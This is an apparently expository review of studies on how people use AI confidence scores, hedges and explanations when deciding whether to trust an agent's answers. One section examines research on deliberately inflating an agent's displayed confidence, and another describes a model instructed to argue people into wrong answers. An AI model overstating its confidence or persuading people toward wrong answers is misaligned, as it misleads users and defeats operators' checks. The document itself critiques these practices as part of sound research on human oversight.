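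The students reported more targets when the score was higher, which Spain and Bliss count as good calibration. The next table shows what the students did with clear images. The last two columns are calculated from the averages in the paper. "Following the score" means always reporting a target at 75% and never at 25%.

| Aid's confidence | Images on which students reported a target | Students' accuracy | Accuracy from following the score |
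|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 52% | 62% | 50% |
| 25% | 34% | 70% | 75% |

At 50%, where the score gave no help, the students did better than chance, so they had some ability to judge for themselves. Yet at 75% and 25% they did worse than if they had followed the score alone. Their behaviour resembles the probability matching that Bliss and others found with ordinary alarms. It made the students less accurate, even though it looks well calibrated.

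Spain and Bliss were more concerned about false alarms. On clear images without a target, students wrongly reported one 63% of the time when the score was 75%, compared with 36% when they had no aid. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that showing confidence is harmful, because people who sensibly report more targets when most images contain one will be wrong more often on the few that don't. When the score was 25%, false alarms fell to 26%.

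The results for poor images are more worrying. Spain and Bliss had told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that the same aid was obsolete. At 75% confidence, students who thought it was advanced reported a target on an average of 20.3 of 24 images, compared with 17.8 for the others. The averages imply that both groups reported a target about as often on images without one as on images with one. They were no longer getting anything useful from the images, and they weren't getting the full benefit of the score either.

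### Better-calibrated trust, the same accuracy

A confidence score can change people's reliance as its designers hoped without improving their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age, education and occupation. A machine-learning model also predicted each person's income bracket. After 20 practice cases, the workers judged 40 people. For each person, they gave their own answer and then chose between it and the model's.

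Half of the workers saw a confidence score, stated as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The experimenters drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%. They had checked that the scores closely matched the model's accuracy, so the model should have been right on about 55% of cases in the lowest band and 95% in the highest.

Workers who saw the scores chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it slightly less often when it was below 60%. Workers without scores chose it about equally often at every level. The pattern was the same when workers had to decide whether to delegate a case to the model without seeing its prediction. But the scores did not significantly change the accuracy of the final answers.

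The arithmetic from the start of this section explains most of this. On their own, the workers were right on 65% of cases and the model on 75%. The model was more accurate than the workers in every band, even where it did little better than chance. Like the operator who is right on 55% of the low-confidence cases, the workers had nothing to gain by taking over.

The workers could have gained a little accuracy on the high-confidence cases by accepting the model's answer more often. Suppose the model was 15 points more accurate than the workers on the top 40% of cases, and the scores led them to accept its answer in 80% of disagreements instead of 60%. Their accuracy on those cases would rise by a fifth of the 15-point gap, or three points, and their overall accuracy by 1.2 points. With 36 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a gain that small, so its result is better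 evidence against a large benefit from the scores than against a small one.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage over the model by withholding one of eight facts, marital status, from it. The workers knew this, but it made no significant difference to how much they relied on the model. Marital status was the most important of the eight facts, yet without it the model's accuracy in testing fell only from 84% to 83%, presumably because the other facts made up for it. Extra information helps an operator only if the agent makes mistakes because it lacks that information.

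Another nine workers saw how much each fact had contributed to the model's prediction, instead of a confidence score. These explanations had no clear effect on when the workers followed the model or on the workers' accuracy, but nine people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

A study can give a misleadingly good result when the AI is much more accurate than the people using it, because anything that makes them follow it more will raise their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues point to an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Showing people the AI's predictions, its accuracy or explanations made their decisions more accurate. But they also accepted more of its wrong answers, so they hadn't learned when to doubt it.

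*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the confidence shown with each prediction had little effect on people's trust in a model, while the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed had more. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result, because a score that is high on some cases and low on others gives people no reason to change their general opinion of the agent. It should change which answers they accept, but a questionnaire about trust in the agent as a whole won't detect that.

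The workers in Zhang and colleagues' study had only 60 cases to get used to a model from 2020. More practice helped people in *Learning to Trust*, and it might have taught these workers to interpret the scores better. But it wouldn't have made them better at the cases that were hard for both them and the model.

### Numbers, words, bars and faces

The format in which a system shows its confidence seems to affect how fast people decide more than what they decide. In *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, Endsley and Kiris (1993) gave 45 US Air Force pilots and 45 students ten combat situations and six driving decisions. Each had three options, and a simulated expert system showed how likely each option was to be the best.

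| How the system showed its confidence | Average decision time |
|---|---|
| High, medium or low | 10.0 seconds |
| Rank (1, 2 or 3) | 12.3 seconds |
| Not shown | 12.9 seconds |
| Bar | 14.0 seconds |
| Percentage | 14.7 seconds |

When Endsley and Kiris combined the two tasks, only the word categories differed significantly from showing no confidence information. In the combat task alone, percentages and bars slowed people down. None of the formats changed which options people chose. The students knew nothing about air combat and picked a worse option 42% of the time, yet they were no more likely to take the system's advice when they could see its confidence. Endsley and Kiris suggest that the students either distrusted the system or didn't care about the outcome.

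In an experiment by Selcon (1990), seeing probabilities helped people decide faster only when the probabilities were clearly different. When they were close, people took longer than if they had seen none. A pilot who reads 41% and 38% has to work out whether the difference matters, but if both options are labelled "medium", she can see at once that the system can't separate them.

Confidence categories show less detail than a percentage, but an operator who only has to accept an answer or work it out herself may not need that detail. Two colours are enough for that choice if the colour changes at the confidence level where the agent's accuracy equals hers. That level differs between people. A display that turns yellow below 70% will prompt an expert to take over cases she handles better than the agent, but it will also prompt a novice to take over cases she handles worse. A percentage lets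 each operator set her own boundary, but takes a few seconds longer to use.

Price hoped that faces would work better than numbers, because people read expressions without effort. She had 100 young adults choose prescription drug plans from a table of 15, with 45 seconds for each choice. An aid suggested a plan, and the person could agree, disagree, or look at four other possible answers before deciding. Separate groups of 20 saw the aid's confidence as a number, a pie chart with a number, a category such as good or bad, or a cartoon face. A fifth group saw no confidence information.

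The format of the confidence score had no significant effect on trust, accuracy, decision time or how people responded to the advice. Another group saw no scores. Price rated each response from 1 to 4: disagreeing at once (1), looking and then disagreeing (2), looking and then agreeing (3), and agreeing at once (4). The aid's accuracy matched its confidence in one block of trials, while in the other it was right 67% of the time whatever confidence it showed.

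| Confidence | Aid's accuracy | Average response, score shown | Average response, score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 2.10 | 2.19 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.62 | 2.49 |
| 75% | 75% | 3.15 | 2.94 |
| 25% | 67% | 2.64 | 2.78 |
| 50% | 67% | 3.38 | 3.54 |
| 75% | 67% | 3.13 | 2.99 |

People who couldn't see the scores responded almost the same way as people who could. When the aid's accuracy matched its confidence, they were more willing to agree with it at higher confidence levels, probably because they could tell from the table that some suggestions were bad. When its accuracy was always 67%, both groups agreed most readily at 50% confidence, perhaps because the questions at that level happened to be easier. If Price had tested only people who saw the scores, the first three rows would have looked like good evidence that scores improve reliance.

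The scores may have had a small effect. As the aid's accuracy rose from 25% to 75%, the average response rose by 1.05 when people saw accurate scores and by 0.75 when they didn't. But Price found no significant difference between any of the groups in how closely their responses tracked the aid's accuracy.

Her scale also mixes checking with agreement. An average of 2.5 could come from people who looked at the other answers every time and agreed half the time, or from people who never looked. Her results therefore show that people became more accepting, but they don't show how much less people checked.

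The icing pilots benefited more clearly from confidence information than Price's plan-choosers did, possibly because the plan-choosers had the facts in front of them and could partly judge each suggestion themselves. A confidence score helps most when the operator has no other quick way to tell a good answer from a bad one, but can do something about a bad one once she knows which answers to check.

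### Flags and double-checking

Instead of showing a score, an agent can mark only its low-confidence answers so that, in theory, the operator spends her time on those. Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (2025), had 130 people supervise a program that labeled pictures as cats or dogs. They saw 15 pictures at a time and had 18 seconds to correct any mistakes. A yellow border meant that the program's confidence was below 80%, and a green border meant it was 80% or more. People started with a $5 bonus and lost 25 cents for each picture left with the wrong label.

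The program made five mistakes in every set and put a yellow border around all of them. For half of the people, the mistakes were ordinary cats and dogs, and for the rest they were other animals, such as squirrels, which the program hadn't been trained to recognise. The second group corrected mistakes slightly faster, taking 9.1 seconds on average instead of 9.6, and said they understood better how the program worked. But they corrected only 4.25 of the five mistakes on average, compared with 4.57 for the first group.

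Harris and colleagues suggest that people with the squirrels may have become complacent and scanned less carefully for errors, but they add that the difference is small and could be due to chance. The missed errors all had yellow borders, so people must have overlooked the flag, run out of time or chosen the wrong label. Complacency about the green pictures can't explain the misses, because none of those pictures contained an error.

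Many people also went back over the green pictures. In answers to questions at the end of the task, some wrote that they had noticed the program was wrong only when its confidence was low, but still checked everything because they didn't trust it. One complained that having to check every box "defeats the purpose of the algorithm". Harris and colleagues didn't measure how often people looked at the green pictures, so the comments show that double-checking happened but not how much time it took.

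People had some reason to double-check the green pictures. A green border meant a confidence of 80% or more, so a person who took the explanation literally could expect up to a fifth of them to be wrong. Each mistake cost 25 cents, so she could lose up to five cents on average for each green picture she didn't check, while checking a photograph of a cat takes about a second. The ten correct green pictures in the first set were only weak evidence that green was always right. By the end of the fifth set she had seen 50, and could have stopped checking them with little risk.

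The time limit mattered, though, because people had only 18 seconds for 15 pictures. That allowed 1.2 seconds per picture for anyone who looked at all of them and 3.6 for anyone who looked only at the yellow ones. People who double-checked the green pictures may therefore have failed to correct some of the flagged mistakes.

The same trade-off applies to the agent at the start of this section, whose high-confidence answers are wrong 5% of the time. If its operator skips those 60 cases, she saves 60 checks and misses three errors. Whether she should skip them depends on how much time an uncaught error takes up. If it takes 100 minutes, each two-minute check on a high-confidence answer, using the better check from the purchase-order example, saves 4 minutes on average, so she should check everything and use the scores only to decide which cases to check most carefully. If it takes 20 minutes,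 a check on a high-confidence answer saves only 0.8 minutes on average, while one on a low-confidence answer saves 6.8. She should then check the 40 low-confidence cases and only an occasional high-confidence one, to make sure that high-confidence answers are still wrong only about 5% of the time.

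## What happens when the agent's confidence is wrong

An operator who doesn't review an agent's high-confidence answers assumes that the scores still indicate the same accuracy as when she last checked them. Scores can be wrong in two ways, and she can correct for only one of them.

Take the agent that is right on 80 of 100 cases: 57 out of one group of 60, and 23 of the other 40. It might score its answers in any of these ways:

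| Scores shown | Accuracy at the higher score | Accuracy at the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 57.5%, matching its accuracy | 95% | 57.5% |
| 99% and 85%, on the same cases | 95% | 57.5% |
| 95% and 57.5%, handed out at random | 80% | 80% |

Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time but always shows a confidence of either 99% or 85%. It is overconfident, but an operator who keeps a record can learn that answers marked 85% are right only slightly more than half the time. If the agent assigns the two scores at random, answers with either score will be right about 80% of the time, and correcting the scores won't help her choose which answers to check. An agent that showed 80% on every answer would be perfectly calibrated but just as useless for this. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, in which every wrong answer gets 99%. If every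 right answer gets slightly more, the scores are severely overconfident but separate right from wrong perfectly.

Developers can also correct a shifted score before the operator sees it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) notes that developers can often do this after training, by fitting a curve that maps the agent's scores to its observed accuracy. Improving discrimination usually requires changing the model or its training.

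Li and Steyvers also calculated how much discrimination is worth. Their formula uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is 0 for a probability of 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about −2.2 for 10%. Suppose the operator is right on a share h of cases and the agent on a share a. She follows the agent whenever its score is above the point where its accuracy equals hers. If d is the gap between the agent's average scores for right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations on the log-odds scale, then

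combined accuracy = a × (1 − Φ(r)) + h × (a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d))

r = (log-odds of h − log-odds of a) / d − d / 2

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The operator replaces a share Φ(r) of the agent's right answers and a share Φ(r + d) of its wrong answers with her own. The next table applies the formula to an operator who is right on 70% of cases.

| | More accurate agent, weak scores | Less accurate agent, strong scores |
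|---|---|---|
| Agent's accuracy alone | 80% | 75% |
| Gap d | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Right answers she replaces | 9% | 18% |
| Wrong answers she replaces | 20% | 72% |
| Combined accuracy | 81% | 84% |

The less accurate agent is the better partner here because she can use its scores to find most of its mistakes. If she were only guessing, she should choose the more accurate agent. The formula also assumes that she does equally well on the cases the agent finds hard, and that she knows where to switch. If the agent is overconfident, she will switch at the wrong point unless she has learned to correct its scores.

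### Learning to read a distorted score

In *Learning to Trust*, the same two researchers tested whether people can learn that correction. Each of 200 people saw 50 short animations of coloured dots. After each one, an agent named the most common colour and showed its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. People judged whether the agent was right, found out at once, and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The colours were equally common, so the agent's confidence was the only useful clue. The agent was right half the time, so nobody could do well by always or never trusting it.

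The researchers assigned people at random to one of four kinds of score. The typical scores below are medians calculated from the paper's settings.

| Scores | Typical score, right answer | Typical score, wrong answer | Accuracy of judgements, first ten cases | Accuracy of judgements, last ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
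| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfident and underconfident scores about as well as they learned to use the standard ones. People with the overconfident agent accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten cases and 19% in the last ten.

The reversed scores were just as informative, but many people failed to learn them. The researchers counted people as non-learners if they got 60% or less of the last 20 cases right. By that rule, 44% of people with reversed scores didn't learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. This measure is approximate, since about one in eight people who were only guessing would pass.

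The researchers explain the learning with a model in which a person converts the stated confidence c into her own estimate v of the chance that the agent is right:

log-odds of v = b + w × log-odds of c

The number b is her baseline trust, and w is how strongly she responds to differences in the score. At the start, people had an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69, so they read a stated 50% as about 65%. After each case, a person adjusts both numbers by a version of the delta rule, each with its own learning rate α:

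new b = b + α<sub>b</sub> × (outcome − v)

new w = w + α<sub>w</sub> × (outcome − v) × log-odds of c

Suppose the agent states 90% and is wrong. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20, so the person's estimate has log-odds of 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, or a probability of about 89%. The outcome is 0, so her prediction error (outcome − v) is −0.89. If both learning rates are 0.1, b falls to 0.51 and w to 0.49, and the next time the agent states 90%, she reads it as 83%.

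| Stated confidence | Her reading before the error | Her reading after it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 36% |
| 50% | 65% | 62% |
| 90% | 89% | 83% |

The error also makes her trust answers with a stated confidence of 10% more, because she now expects both high and low scores to be less informative. If the agent had been wrong at a stated 50%, only b would have changed, because the log-odds of 50% are zero.

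By the end, the average b had fallen to −1.9 for people with the overconfident agent and risen to 2.5 for those with the underconfident one. The average w had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in both of these groups and in the standard one. The model matched 75% of people's individual judgements.

Using reversed scores correctly requires a negative w. People who learned to do this reached an average w of −2.15, while non-learners ended at 0.01. A value this close to zero means the non-learners had stopped paying attention to the score, which is reasonable when it seems to make no sense. Their fitted learning rates for w were also much lower, but this explains little because the researchers had grouped people by whether they learned.

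The paper also suggests that people with the overconfident agent quickly lost trust when they saw it make confident mistakes. That is unlikely given the experiment's settings, because only about one in 70 of this agent's wrong answers would have appeared with a score of 80% or more, and most people never saw one. The experiment shows that people can correct for a steady shift in the scores, but it provides much less evidence about how they react to an agent that is occasionally certain and wrong.

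### When feedback is scarce

The experiment made learning easy in other ways too. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one more than 99% of the time (or a lower score, in the reversed condition). Each person saw about 25 errors, while an operator whose agent is right on 98% of purchase orders would see about one error in the same number of cases, and only if she checked them all. The people in the experiment also had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the score. An operator with such knowledge could use it to catch errors without feedback, but she might have more trouble learning how well the score predicted errors.

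In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues in Singapore tested 126 people without giving them feedback. In ten practice cases and 30 test cases, each person said which of three US cities a photograph showed, saw a simulated agent's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. People alone were right about 65% of the time and the agent 70%. In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the agent was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice.

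| | Underconfident | Well calibrated | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average stated confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Adoption of its advice, no help | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| People who recognised the miscalibration, no help | 29% | – | 26% |
| People who recognised it, with help | 76% | – | 74% |
| Points of accuracy gained from the agent, no help | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Points of accuracy gained from the agent, with help | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

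Without help, most people thought the miscalibrated scores were about right, and they had little way of knowing otherwise. Even with feedback, an agent that is right on seven of ten cases when its scores imply eight is hard to distinguish from a well-calibrated one, so the explicit statement probably accounted for most of the effect in the second experiment.

Yet recognising the problem didn't significantly improve people's final answers. Those who knew that the agent was overconfident accepted less of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice. They trusted its answers less, although its accuracy hadn't changed. One possible reason is that the researchers illustrated overconfidence with an agent that claimed 90% and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who took 20 points off every score would have followed the agent too little. But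 this can't explain why people also kept rejecting the underconfident agent's advice after a warning that it was better than it claimed. To use a score well, the operator needs to know how far off it is, as well as whether it is too high or too low. People in the dot experiment learned the size of the error from many cases with feedback.

Conversation may make the learning even harder. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people discussed two-option questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025 that was instructed to argue for a given answer. Like the agent with reversed scores, a model that is always wrong about such questions is as informative as one that is always right. In the first experiment, people found out after each of four conversations that the model had been wrong, but it still persuaded 61% of them on a fifth question they felt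 unsure about. In a later experiment, people had already answered the fifth question correctly and with great confidence. With feedback, a model that had always been right talked 67% of them out of the correct answer, and one that had always been wrong talked 21% out of it. Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference (38% and 48%). But four conversations are far fewer than 50 cases, and with more, people might have learned to do the opposite of what the model advised.

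### Effects on self-confidence

An operator deciding whether to follow an agent also needs to judge her own accuracy, and the agent's confidence scores may change that judgement. To study this, the Singapore team later had 270 people predict incomes from census data (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *As Confidence Aligns*). Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an agent, then 40 alone again. The agent's accuracy and average confidence were both 80%, while people alone were right 64% of the time.

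While people worked with the agent, their average confidence in their own answers moved closer to 80%, and stayed closer after the agent was gone. People who saw the correct answers changed less, and by the last stage their shift was no longer statistically significant. People didn't have to use the agent's advice for their confidence to shift. It made no clear difference whether they made the final decision, shared it with the agent or just watched the agent decide.

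People's self-confidence moved closer to the agent's, but their accuracy didn't change. During the stage with the agent, about three-quarters of people were overconfident but less confident than the agent, so this shift made them more overconfident. Before they met the agent, more confident people were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17, but afterwards confidence and accuracy were not significantly related. When the agent acted as an adviser, people whose self-confidence was further from their accuracy rejected more of its good advice, and the final decisions were less accurate.

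Every group worked with an agent, so the evidence doesn't fully show that the agent caused the change. Practice alone could have made people more confident without making them more accurate. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began above 80% became less confident, which practice wouldn't explain. But that drop could have happened without the agent's influence, because people with unusually high scores on one measurement tend to score closer to the average on the next.

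If an overconfident agent has the same effect, its confidence scores will raise both the operator's trust in the agent and her self-confidence. Whether she then follows the agent more or less will depend on which rises more.

### Should an agent overstate its confidence?

People often give good advice too little weight, so an agent might help them by exaggerating. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this. They collected thousands of cases in which people answered a question, saw advice with a confidence level, and could revise their answer. People changed their response in only about half of them. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to find the distortion that should make final answers most accurate:

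log-odds shown = α × true log-odds + β

Here the log-odds refer to the answer the agent recommends, and α and β are settings the designer chooses, not learning rates. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and 90% as 96%. With these settings, no advice appears with a confidence below 73%.

The researchers then tested the fitted distortion on new people, 50 for each of four tasks. Half saw the original confidence and half saw the inflated version. Inflation improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks. In a repeat with British participants, it added 8.5 percentage points when people judged the period of a painting and 1.7 when they identified a city. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the American and British results.

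The gains were largest on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate. It was right about 90% of the time on paintings and 87% on cities, while people alone were right 64% and 71% of the time, so following it more was bound to help, as with Lai and Tan's deception detector. The same inflated confidence would do harm if the agent were less accurate than the operator. The advice was also an average of earlier participants' answers, not an AI model's output, so its mistakes may have differed from a model's.

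An obvious objection is that inflating the scores is dishonest. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that it can mislead people, and say they don't propose the method for practical use. Li and colleagues add that a company with a stake in the outcome could adjust an agent's confidence to steer users into choices that are bad for them. Inflation can also defeat an operator's precautions. If she checks only answers that score below 70%, and the agent never shows less than 73%, she will check nothing.

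The benefit of exaggerating confidence may not last, either. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people no feedback on individual questions and assumed their reactions stayed the same. In *Learning to Trust*, the overconfident scores were one unit of log-odds higher than the standard ones, the same shift as in the β = 1 example. People largely corrected for it within 50 cases. An agent that exaggerates to users who get feedback may soon have to exaggerate more to have the same effect. Users who get no feedback may stay misled, and they are also least able to notice when the agent deserves less trust.

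*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proposes an alternative that keeps the scores calibrated. Even when an agent is well calibrated overall, its higher scores can go with a lower chance of being right in the cases where the operator feels sure. An operator who sensibly trusts higher scores more will then make mistakes. The paper proves that if designers remove these reversals while keeping the scores calibrated, there is a simple policy of giving more weight to higher confidence, whether the agent's or the operator's, that is close to the best possible. It does not show that people would follow that policy.

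### Recovery after confident errors

In the experiments so far, the confidence scores were wrong in the same way throughout. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent whose scores become misleading for a short time and then recover. People saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated agent's answer and confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then learned the result. For the first ten questions, the scores were a good guide to whether the answers were right. Some people then saw a run of wrong answers with scores between 70% and 100%, after which the scores were a good guide again.

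| Confident errors in a row | Average bet, to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
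| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

The drop in bets after a single confident error was not statistically significant. After five such errors, people still bet about a fifth less than the control group in the last 20 questions, even though they were again nearly as good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This is slower than simple learning would predict. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, five errors would lose more than 99% of their influence after 45 more questions. But some of the caution was reasonable. By the end, a person who had seen five confident errors had also seen about 14 right answers with scores of 70% or more. About a quarter of these high-scoring answers had therefore been wrong, and she couldn't know whether the bad spell would return.

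Underconfidence also did harm. Some people instead saw five right answers with confidence scores between 10% and 40%. Their bets fell less than those of people who saw five confident errors, but their later earnings fell almost as much, to 4.2 cents per question compared with 4.0. In the Singapore team's study with photographs, the underconfident and overconfident agents likewise reduced the gain in accuracy by about the same amount.

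When the questions mixed trivia and mathematics and the agent made confident errors on only one kind, participants bet less on both, by 0.9 cents on the affected kind and 0.5 cents on the other. The experiment lasted about seven minutes, so it can't show how long the loss of trust would last in someone who uses an agent every day, or whether a week away from the agent would help restore it. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect.

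## How language models express confidence and how people read it

In most of the experiments so far, the agent showed its confidence as a number or a colour next to its answer. Chatbots and other agents built on language models usually show only text, so the operator has to judge from the wording how much to trust it. Developers can also estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it calculates, how often it gives the same answer to a repeated question, or the confidence it reports.

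A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Suppose it has to answer a question with A, B, C or D, and the probabilities of those letters are 0.24, 0.06, 0.48 and 0.02. Dividing C's probability by the sum of all four, 0.80, gives a confidence of 60% in C. Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because a low probability may only mean that the model could have phrased the same answer differently. One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of those two words.

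A developer can also ask the model the same question many times. If seven of ten replies give the same year for a battle, the model's confidence in that year is 70%. This method needs no access to the probabilities, but it takes ten times as much computing. It fails when the model has learned a popular misconception, because the model will give the same wrong year every time.

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it. It may reply "80%" or "fairly sure", but it generates those words like any others, and they may not match the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which such statements were a less accurate guide than the probabilities to whether an answer was correct.

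Users normally see only what the model writes, which often includes nothing about confidence, so they have to judge the answer by how fluent, detailed or long it is. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), empathy and pleasantries can also make a system seem more competent than it is.

### What users can tell from an explanation

Steyvers and his colleagues measured how much of a model's internal confidence users pick up. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions, along with the answers and explanations given by one of three models released between 2022 and 2024, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers then took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculated how often the right one had the higher confidence, where guessing would give 50%.

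| Model and type of question | Model's accuracy | Right answer scored higher, by internal confidence | Right answer scored higher, by people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 63% | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people reading the explanations did little better than chance. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. For GPT-3.5, their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

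The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers spread the questions evenly across levels of the models' internal confidence, which probably made them harder than usual. People used to a chatbot that is mostly right would overestimate its accuracy on such questions even if they knew its usual accuracy exactly. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling which answers were right.

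In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, with a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's responses had a median length of 115 words with a long explanation, 34 with a short one and about 9 with none. The wording strongly affected the 179 participants' estimates. They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them pick out the right answers. The right answer got the higher estimate 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. Both figures are low partly because the models wrote "I am sure" as often about doubtful answers as about safe ones.

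Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant whose wording matched the model's internal confidence by keeping only the judgements where the two happened to match. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the model's actual accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Nobody used an assistant whose wording matched throughout. Someone who did might learn to rely on the wording more, as people in the dot experiment learned to use numerical scores.

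Matched wording didn't make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across these experiments, people gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in Zhang and colleagues' income study, people's trust was better calibrated, but their own answers were no better than the model's.

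### Hedged and plain answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Most participants also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced in July 2023, four of them right and four wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge.

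| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Final answers that were right | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right than people who saw none. The averages imply, very roughly, that they accepted half of the AI's wrong answers, while the other group accepted two-thirds.

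Because the hedges were random, they gave people no information about which answers were wrong. They helped because they made people rely less on an AI that was wrong half the time, and people could get 74% of the questions right without it. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same hedges would probably have wasted people's time or made them less accurate.

The hedges also led to some extra checking, but this increase was much smaller than the drop in searching from having an AI answer. People reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without. People with no AI searched for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw AI answers but no hedges.

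Agreement and accuracy didn't differ significantly between people who saw first-person hedges and people who saw impersonal ones, although Kim and colleagues emphasise that first-person hedges worked and impersonal ones had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. When hedged and unhedged answers are compared within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect, lowering agreement from 85% to 71%, while the first-person hedge lowered it from 80% to 73%. The clearest difference was that people were less willing to use the system in future if it used first-person hedges, which gives a company a commercial reason to avoid them.

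People also tend to rely on answers stated without a hedge. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked them to choose between relying on the answer and looking it up later. They relied on about 90% of replies that began with a phrase like "I'm certain it's", and on about 90% of those that began plainly, with words like "The answer is". They chose to look up about 90% of the answers that began with a hedge.

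Hedges had a much smaller effect in the medical experiment, where people still agreed with most hedged answers. The people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment saw only the opening words of each answer and could look up the answer without penalty, so the result probably exaggerates how strongly a hedge affects someone who can read the whole answer. It is better evidence that people treat an unhedged answer as a confident one.

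In 2023, language models rarely hedged unless asked. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from that year on multiple-choice questions with four options. Even with prompts that mostly asked for expressions of certainty or step-by-step reasoning, the models used confident phrases in 20% of their answers and hedges in only 14%. Answers with confident phrases were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but readers who took phrases like "I'm certain" literally would have accepted many wrong answers.

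People can learn from feedback how far to trust an agent's expressions of confidence and doubt. In a game of 50 questions, groups of 25 people decided whether to rely on each answer and then found out whether they had decided correctly. When the agent used confident phrases for right answers and hedges for wrong ones, people decided correctly 97% of the time. For a second group, the agent gave five wrong answers confidently in the first 20 questions, and for a third, it hedged on five right answers.

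| Agent's early mistakes in wording | Correct decisions while the wording was misleading | Correct decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Confident phrases on wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedges on right answers | 66% | 98% |

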